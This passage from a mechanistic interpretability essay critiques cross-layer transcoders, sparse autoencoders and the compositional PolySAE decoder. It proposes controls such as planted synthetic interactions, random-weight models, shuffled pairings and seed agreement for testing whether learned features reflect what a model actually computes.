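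The CLT that Lange and colleagues analysed in detail had about two active latents on average, more than using the network's own neurons would require. So although sparsity can favour a shortcut, the number of active latents alone doesn't explain why training settled on this one. The penalty on decoder length or the path that training took may also have mattered.

Lookup tables are also much less practical for larger tasks. If the network joined ten XORs instead of two, a lookup table would have to cover the 1,024 inputs that make the answer true, while the two-step method would need only 21 neurons. A language model's CLT can't memorise every input, though it might still take shortcuts for common ones.

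The evidence from language models is preliminary. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of a CLT's contribution to the model's top prediction came from the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders every layer contributed a similar share. We would expect these patterns if CLTs skip steps, but we would also expect them to some extent if early layers compute features that later layers only strengthen.

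Lange and colleagues also compared how the two tools explained a model's prediction of "sell" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer transcoders had latents for present-tense verbs in lists, which were also active on other kinds of text. Steering against these latents made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The CLT had no counterpart to these latents, and its account of the prediction looked like pure memorisation. The steering results suggest that the CLT missed something the model uses. But the true mechanism is unknown, and some of the intermediate steps shown by the per-layer transcoders may not exist in the model.

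Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two open CLTs. The more a latent relied on its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But CLTs are meant to capture features that several layers build together, and such features might not resemble any single neuron anyway.

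The most direct fix would be to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to 12 layers counts 12 times. Lange and colleagues haven't tested this. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, the distribution of active latents across layers changed little.

### Many subcircuits with the same outputs

Knowing a network's weights doesn't always settle what its mechanism is. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They then searched its *subcircuits*, which keep some of the neurons and connections and delete the rest, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They interpreted the neurons in each of these as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in every way consistent with the neurons' values. This gave 45,543 interpretations, or about 536 per subcircuit on average.

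Interventions didn't single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps of each of two formulas for XOR. A match counted as perfect if changing the neurons' values always changed the output as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect matches in all, including some for each formula.

The problem got worse in larger networks, as the median number of interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the extra gates left less of the network unused. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working subcircuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

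Many of these subcircuits probably differ only slightly, and XOR is a very simple task with only four basic inputs. Language models have to handle far more varied inputs, which rule out more explanations. Even so, a tool shouldn't get credit for finding a model's mechanism just because its account reproduces the model's outputs. It is safer to build a mechanism into the test, as Lange and colleagues did, than to infer one from a trained network and treat it as the right answer.

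### A test with planted interactions

Olah's transcoder combined numbers that the network processes separately, while the CLT replaced a real composition with direct paths from the inputs. Both had additive decoders. One could test whether interaction terms make such errors more or less common by planting interactions in artificial activations, fitting decoders with and without interaction terms, and counting the false and missed interactions in each.

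I found no study that has done this. Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on language models, and the features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark combine only by addition. The closest precedent is probably the test of DISCOVER on two hand-built encodings, only one of which was compositional. I propose a design below.

The experimenter chooses a list of feature directions dᵢ, draws a strength zᵢ for each feature, and generates activations as

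x = Σ zᵢdᵢ + γ Σ zᵢzⱼcᵢⱼ

The second sum covers only the planted pairs, and γ sets how strongly they interact. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's software would need little change, because it already lets users adjust the features' strengths before it adds the features together. One could reserve some directions for interactions and set each one's strength to the product of two other features' strengths.

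These feature strengths have to vary. If every feature is either absent or has a strength of 1, an interaction vector is indistinguishable from a separate feature that appears exactly when both parts are present, so the test has no right answer.

Data without interactions should include cases that might tempt a flexible decoder to invent them:

| Data | γ | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 0 | No interactions |
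| A third feature usually accompanies certain pairs | 0 | No interactions |
| Single features change direction as they get stronger | 0 | No interactions |
| Planted pairs | above 0 | The planted pairs |

In the second dataset, a decoder could use a product in place of a separate feature, as in the earlier "brand" example. The third dataset tests whether PolySAE's squares of single latents also cause it to show interactions between different latents. The experimenter would generate this dataset by adding a term such as zᵢ²sᵢ for some features, with no products of different features.

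The experimenter should train both tools on the same data and give them comparable numbers of parameters. L0 is harder to match fairly because an additive dictionary needs an extra active latent whenever a planted interaction is present, and PolySAE doesn't. An L0 that is too low can also make an ordinary SAE mix correlated features. So the experimenter should train both tools at several values of L0, with several random starting points for each.

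To count errors, one would first match each learned latent to the planted feature with the most similar direction, using each feature only once. For PolySAE, the decoder's weights determine the interaction vector for each pair of matched latents. A planted interaction counts as found if this vector is long enough at typical feature strengths and points in roughly the right direction. If the vector is long for a pair with no planted interaction, that interaction counts as invented.

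In an additive dictionary, a planted interaction counts as found if a dedicated latent points along cᵢⱼ and is active mainly when both features are present. A latent that responds only to a combination of features that don't interact, like the one for p in Olah's experiment, counts as an invention. One could score separately whether a tool connects the combination to its parts.

Suppose an experimenter plants 500 interactions among 2,000 features, which form 1,999,000 pairs. If PolySAE returns 600 interactions and 450 of them are correct, it has missed 50 planted interactions and returned 150 false ones. The experimenter should report these counts as well as error rates, because with almost two million pairs, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 2,000 false interactions, four for every planted one.

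PolySAE's shared weights give almost every pair of features some interaction, so the result depends on how long an interaction vector must be to count. One could choose this threshold on a separate sample of the independent data, where every reported interaction is false, and keep it fixed for the other datasets.

PolySAE might also miss interactions because its decoder can't express them. To test this, the planted data should come in two versions, one with interaction vectors generated by PolySAE's own formula and one with arbitrary vectors. If PolySAE fails on the first version, the problem is in the encoder or the training, since the decoder can express those vectors. If it succeeds on the first version but fails on the second, sharing weights between pairs is probably too restrictive.

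The same data could help calibrate the evidence from real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses synthetic data this way to check whether common scores for SAEs track their true quality. If PolySAE's interaction strengths were also nearly uncorrelated with co-occurrence on data with no interactions, the correlation of 0.06 on GPT-2 Small would not be evidence of composition. Likewise, if PolySAE's latents separated known categories better than an SAE's even with γ at zero, its advantage in probing might not come from composition.

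These artificial activations would test only whether a tool describes a state correctly. Testing claims about computation would require a network that forms the products itself. The Boolean network is a simple starting point, because its second layer computes (e + f)(g + h) on binary inputs. One could fit transcoders with additive and compositional decoders to it, then test them on inputs between −1 and 1 that were absent from their training data. On those inputs, the second layer's ReLU no longer equals the product, so a decoder that had learned a formula that fits only the 16 original inputs would give the wrong answer.

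## Ruling out a decoder that fits patterns the model does not use

A decoder with interaction terms can match activations better even if the model does not use those interactions. For example, the product of the "star" and "coffee" features can stand in for a separate brand feature that is usually active when both are.

Activations contain many regularities that come from the text or from the network's architecture, and later layers don't use all of them. Training rewards a decoder for fitting any regularity that reduces the error, and interaction terms give it more freedom to do so. A compositional decoder could therefore score better than an additive one even on a model that only adds its features together.

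Deleting an interaction term from the model's activations tests whether later layers use it. The controls in the table test more specific versions of the argument's other premises.

| Premise | Control |
|---|---|
| Any extra parameters would have improved the score | An additive dictionary with as many parameters |
| It doesn't matter which latents the decoder pairs | The same decoder with shuffled partners |
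| The activations contain interactions that the model didn't learn | The same tools on a model with random weights |
| The interactions record habits of the training text | Text from a new source |
| Many different sets of interactions fit equally well | Training runs from different random seeds |

Description length also penalises more flexible decoders, but only very slightly with hundreds of millions of training tokens. Withholding combinations from training, as McCoy and colleagues did with DISCOVER, is a stricter check, though the experimenter has to know the combinations in advance. The same concern applies to additive dictionaries. Olah's transcoder had an additive decoder and still learned a latent for a single repeated input.

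### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether common scores can distinguish a learned dictionary from a partly random one. Each artificial activation in its first experiment has 100 numbers and combines about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions. The SAEs have 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings match the data.

When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data, so the features could be recovered, and the difference came from how each SAE enforces sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly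 all of them among the most common.

The second experiment uses real models to compare trained SAEs with three baselines. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random vectors while the rest of the SAE trains. A *frozen encoder* keeps its random directions, and the SAE learns only thresholds and a decoder. A *soft-frozen decoder* can adjust its vectors, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

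The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. In the editing test, the experimenter swaps latents to change one fact, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while keeping French as the language spoken in Paris. The score averages success at changing that fact and at preserving the others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy with one latent | Editing score |
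|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's conclusion that the baselines "match" trained SAEs seems too strong. The paper compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each score, and no single baseline matched it on all three scores. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

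The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. Its vectors can take the form 0.8r + 0.6f, where r is the random starting direction and f is a learned direction perpendicular to it. Such a vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. This baseline can therefore learn a lot about the model's features. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test because its directions stay random, and it did much worse than the trained SAE on explained variance and editing.

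But it came within three points on probing, where PolySAE has its clearest advantage over ordinary SAEs. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a category by chance. Dictionary size can't explain PolySAE's lead, because both tools had the same number of latents, but a similar baseline could show whether the learned interactions explain it. The test would be to freeze C₂ and C₃, the matrices that only the interaction terms use, at random values, hold the λs fixed, and train everything else. If the lead remained, the learned interaction vectors would not be its cause.

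### Models with random weights

One can also randomise the model instead of the dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before training, and versions whose trained weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the network's input.

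A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled latent from text that activated it, then judged whether marked tokens in a text fitted the explanation. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for random and trained networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so that nothing in the network's input identified the token.

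A random network can give sensible latents because language is already sparse, with any one concept absent from most text. If the vectors entering a layer have the form x = Dz, where z has few nonzero entries, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions of the features but leaves z unchanged, so the features are just as sparse. In toy experiments, random MLPs seemed to make their inputs even sparser.

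In trained models, however, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract features, while in random models most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores can't establish that SAEs capture what a model learned in training, not that SAEs fail to capture it. The paper was earlier titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the newer title shifts the criticism from the SAEs to the metrics.

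Other experiments have found larger differences between trained and random models. Bricken and others at Anthropic could distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones by interpretability scores, and Karvonen and others found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in their smallest models. They suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare.

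The same control is at least as important for interaction terms. In a random MLP, some neurons fire only when two features are present together, because of their random weights and thresholds. The MLP's output therefore contains interactions before any training, and a compositional decoder could find them. These interactions would be real, but they wouldn't be evidence that language models learn to combine concepts.

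### Control tasks and alignment maps

Researchers who train probes met this problem earlier. If a probe can predict a word's part of speech from its activation, the activation may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have memorised which words are nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising them. A score of 97% on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that the activations represent them if the probe also scores 95% on random labels, and much stronger evidence if it scores 60%.

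A similar dispute concerns *causal abstraction*, a way of testing whether a network implements an algorithm. The algorithm has an intermediate variable, such as the order in which two names appear. An *alignment map* is an invertible function that converts an activation into a list of numbers, a few of which represent that variable. The experimenter replaces those few with the corresponding numbers from another input, converts the list back into an activation and runs the remaining layers. The network passes the test if its output changes as the algorithm's would.

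Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be any invertible function. For any network and any algorithm, some map passes it perfectly, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer has at least one activation that leads to each possible output.
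- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, the map can act as a giant lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can send every combination of swapped numbers to some activation that produces the required output. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network only has to supply the outputs.

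In the experiments, such maps also worked on networks that couldn't do the task. On IOI, a task that requires choosing between two names, a flexible map passed the test perfectly on untrained Pythia models of every size tried. Pythia-410M began to learn IOI only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. A linear map succeeded only as the model learned the task.

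These maps may be overfitted. They worked on new sentences with familiar names but mostly failed when the names were absent from their training data. The proof shows that a map exists, but not that training will find it. For one of the algorithms tested on a small network, even the flexible map stayed at about 50%.

Researchers could also allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although some features need several dimensions. That supports the restriction, but researchers who mostly search with linear tools would be unlikely to find exceptions. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much accuracy should justify a more complex map.

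PolySAE is far less flexible than these maps, so the proof doesn't apply to it. But we still have to ask how much improvement would justify its extra freedom, and the failure on new names is a good reason to test PolySAE on unfamiliar text.

### How a linear map can join unrelated directions

A map restricted to linear functions can still fit patterns the model doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, considered a made-up English rule in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". A model's activations usually contain one direction that separates male from female subjects and another that influences whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two into a single coordinate. Swapping that coordinate between sentences then changes the verb according to the subject's gender, although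 the model itself never connects gender to verb number.

They found such a map for Pythia-1B, and another for two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. The second seemed to locate the variable that records whether to carry a one. Removing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left accuracy at 99.1%. Other parts of the model might compensate for the loss, but the result suggests that addition doesn't depend on these dimensions.

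Sutter and colleagues speculate that SAEs could merge unrelated directions in the same way. An interaction term might also do this, by pairing latents that detect a context with a vector that happens to steer the output. PolySAE is partly protected because training rewards an interaction vector only for matching something in the activations. This protection is weak for rare pairs, because their vectors depend mostly on how the model fits more common pairs.

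This complicates the deletion test for interaction terms. Suppose PolySAE's interaction term adds 2 units of the brand direction to a token's reconstruction, but the real activation contains none. Subtracting the term from the activation leaves −2 units, which may change the model's prediction and make the term look important. A safer test sets the activation's own component along that direction to its average over tokens. If the component was already average, nothing changes, and the test correctly finds no effect.

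### A procedure for comparing two decoders

The comparison should use the difference between the two decoders' scores (the *lead*), because most controls lower both scores. Both tools also need the same training text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that merely choosing more varied training activations raised interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons but generally worsened reconstruction.

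Random-weight models are easy to obtain for Pythia because its developers published the weights from before training, and Koromilas and colleagues already have PolySAEs for two Pythia models. Randomised weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones are probably a stricter control, since Heap and colleagues found that they resembled the trained models more closely. If the additive and compositional decoders explained 80% and 84% of the variance on the trained model, and 78% and 81% on the random one, then three points of the compositional decoder's four-point lead could be explained without learning. A lead as large on the random model as on the trained one would be evidence that the compositional decoder does not describe learned composition. Loss recovered is useless for this comparison because a random model predicts text badly whether or not its activations are replaced with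 the decoder's reconstruction.

Shuffling which latents are paired is the closest equivalent of a control task. After removing the squares and cubes of single latents, the test keeps the encoder fixed and gives each latent the interaction weights of another that is active about as often. For example, "star" and "coffee" might receive the interaction vector that belonged to "Canada" and "oil". The linear part of the decoder then needs refitting for both the original and the shuffled pairs, because it had adapted to the original interactions. If the shuffled decoder keeps most of the lead over an additive dictionary, the particular pairs don't matter and shouldn't be interpreted as concepts.

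The equal-parameter control adds latents to the additive dictionary until it has as many parameters as the compositional tool. PolySAE's extra parameters are equivalent to about 1,280 latents on Gemma-2-2B and 448 on GPT-2 Small. This is a generous number, because the weights used only for interactions are equivalent to just 64 latents on GPT-2 Small. If the larger additive dictionary does as well as the compositional tool, the tool's lead came from its size. This control matters mainly for PolySAE's probing and steering results, because PolySAE has no consistent lead in reconstruction error or loss recovered.

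Koromilas and colleagues measured reconstruction on held-out text from the same source as the training text, so their results can't show whether the interactions depend on that source. A test of this should use new text that breaks the associations a decoder could exploit with a product. For "star" and "coffee", the text might describe a star chef who opens a coffee bar. A decoder that used the product of these two features as a substitute for a separate brand feature would add the brand where it doesn't belong, and its error would rise. Both decoders will probably do worse on an unfamiliar source, so a rise in error alone is weak evidence. If the compositional decoder's lead disappeared or reversed on such text, that would count against it.

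### Agreement between training runs

If the activations determine which latents interact, training runs that start from different random weights should produce the same interactions. PolySAE's published reconstruction and probing results don't show how much its interactions vary between runs.

Ghosh and colleagues studied the related question of whether an SAE trained on less data learns the same latents. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired each latent with one in the reference, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

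| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. So two dictionaries can perform almost equally well while most of their latents differ.

Agreement between seeds could be lower still. In two of the three published examples of matched latents, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs, such as 2782. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same random weights, which may explain some of the agreement.

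Earlier studies, which Ghosh and colleagues summarise, did vary the seed. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learned substantially different features. Gerasimov and others found that the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction and fell into groups whose subspaces reappeared across seeds. The data may therefore determine a subspace but not how the SAE divides it into latents.

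Interactions are harder to reproduce than latents because both latents in a pair have to reappear. If 29% of latents have a match and matches are independent, both latents have a match in only about 8% of pairs. A fair test would compare the directions of the interaction vectors in the two runs for those pairs only. It would also need a baseline, because all of a PolySAE's interaction vectors on GPT-2 Small lie in a 64-dimensional space. If two runs used the same space, even unrelated vectors would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.13 in magnitude, compared with 0.04 in the full 768 dimensions. The baseline would be each vector's similarity to the vectors of other pairs in the second run.

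If matched pairs agreed no better than other pairs, that would be strong evidence against treating the interactions as parts of the model, because the same activations would support many incompatible sets of interactions. Agreement would be weaker evidence in favour, because two runs can learn the same misleading regularity from the same text. The seed test therefore needs to be used with the other controls.

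The whole procedure is practical on a single A100 graphics card. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that training an SAE with 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B took about 12 hours on one such card. Training an ordinary SAE, a larger SAE and a PolySAE on both a trained and a random model, with three seeds each, requires 18 runs, which would take about nine days at that rate. PolySAE's training steps may be slower, but its published versions have far fewer latents.

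### The same controls for an additive dictionary

Additive dictionaries should be tested with the same controls. They have no pairs to shuffle, so a frozen decoder replaces the shuffled partners. The table lists what would count against an additive dictionary and what researchers have found so far.

| Control | Result that counts against the additive dictionary | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|
| Random-weight model | It scores as well there as on the trained model | Interpretability scores are often similar, but latents on trained models are more abstract |
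| Frozen random decoder | Learning the decoder vectors brings little benefit | Trained SAEs explain much more variance, with a smaller and less consistent benefit in probing |
| Compositional decoder with equal parameters | The compositional decoder does better at the same L0 | PolySAE does better in probing, but not consistently in reconstruction or loss recovered |
| New text | Latents for familiar combinations fail when their parts appear in new ones | General-purpose SAEs do worse than specialised ones on medical text, which doesn't isolate new combinations |
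| Different seeds | Few latents reappear | Separate runs learn substantially different latents |

Ordinary SAEs therefore already do poorly on some of these controls, especially agreement between seeds, so instability in PolySAE's latents would not by itself favour the additive dictionary. The results would favour the additive dictionary if PolySAE's latents reappeared across runs but their interactions didn't, because the interactions are what the compositional decoder adds.
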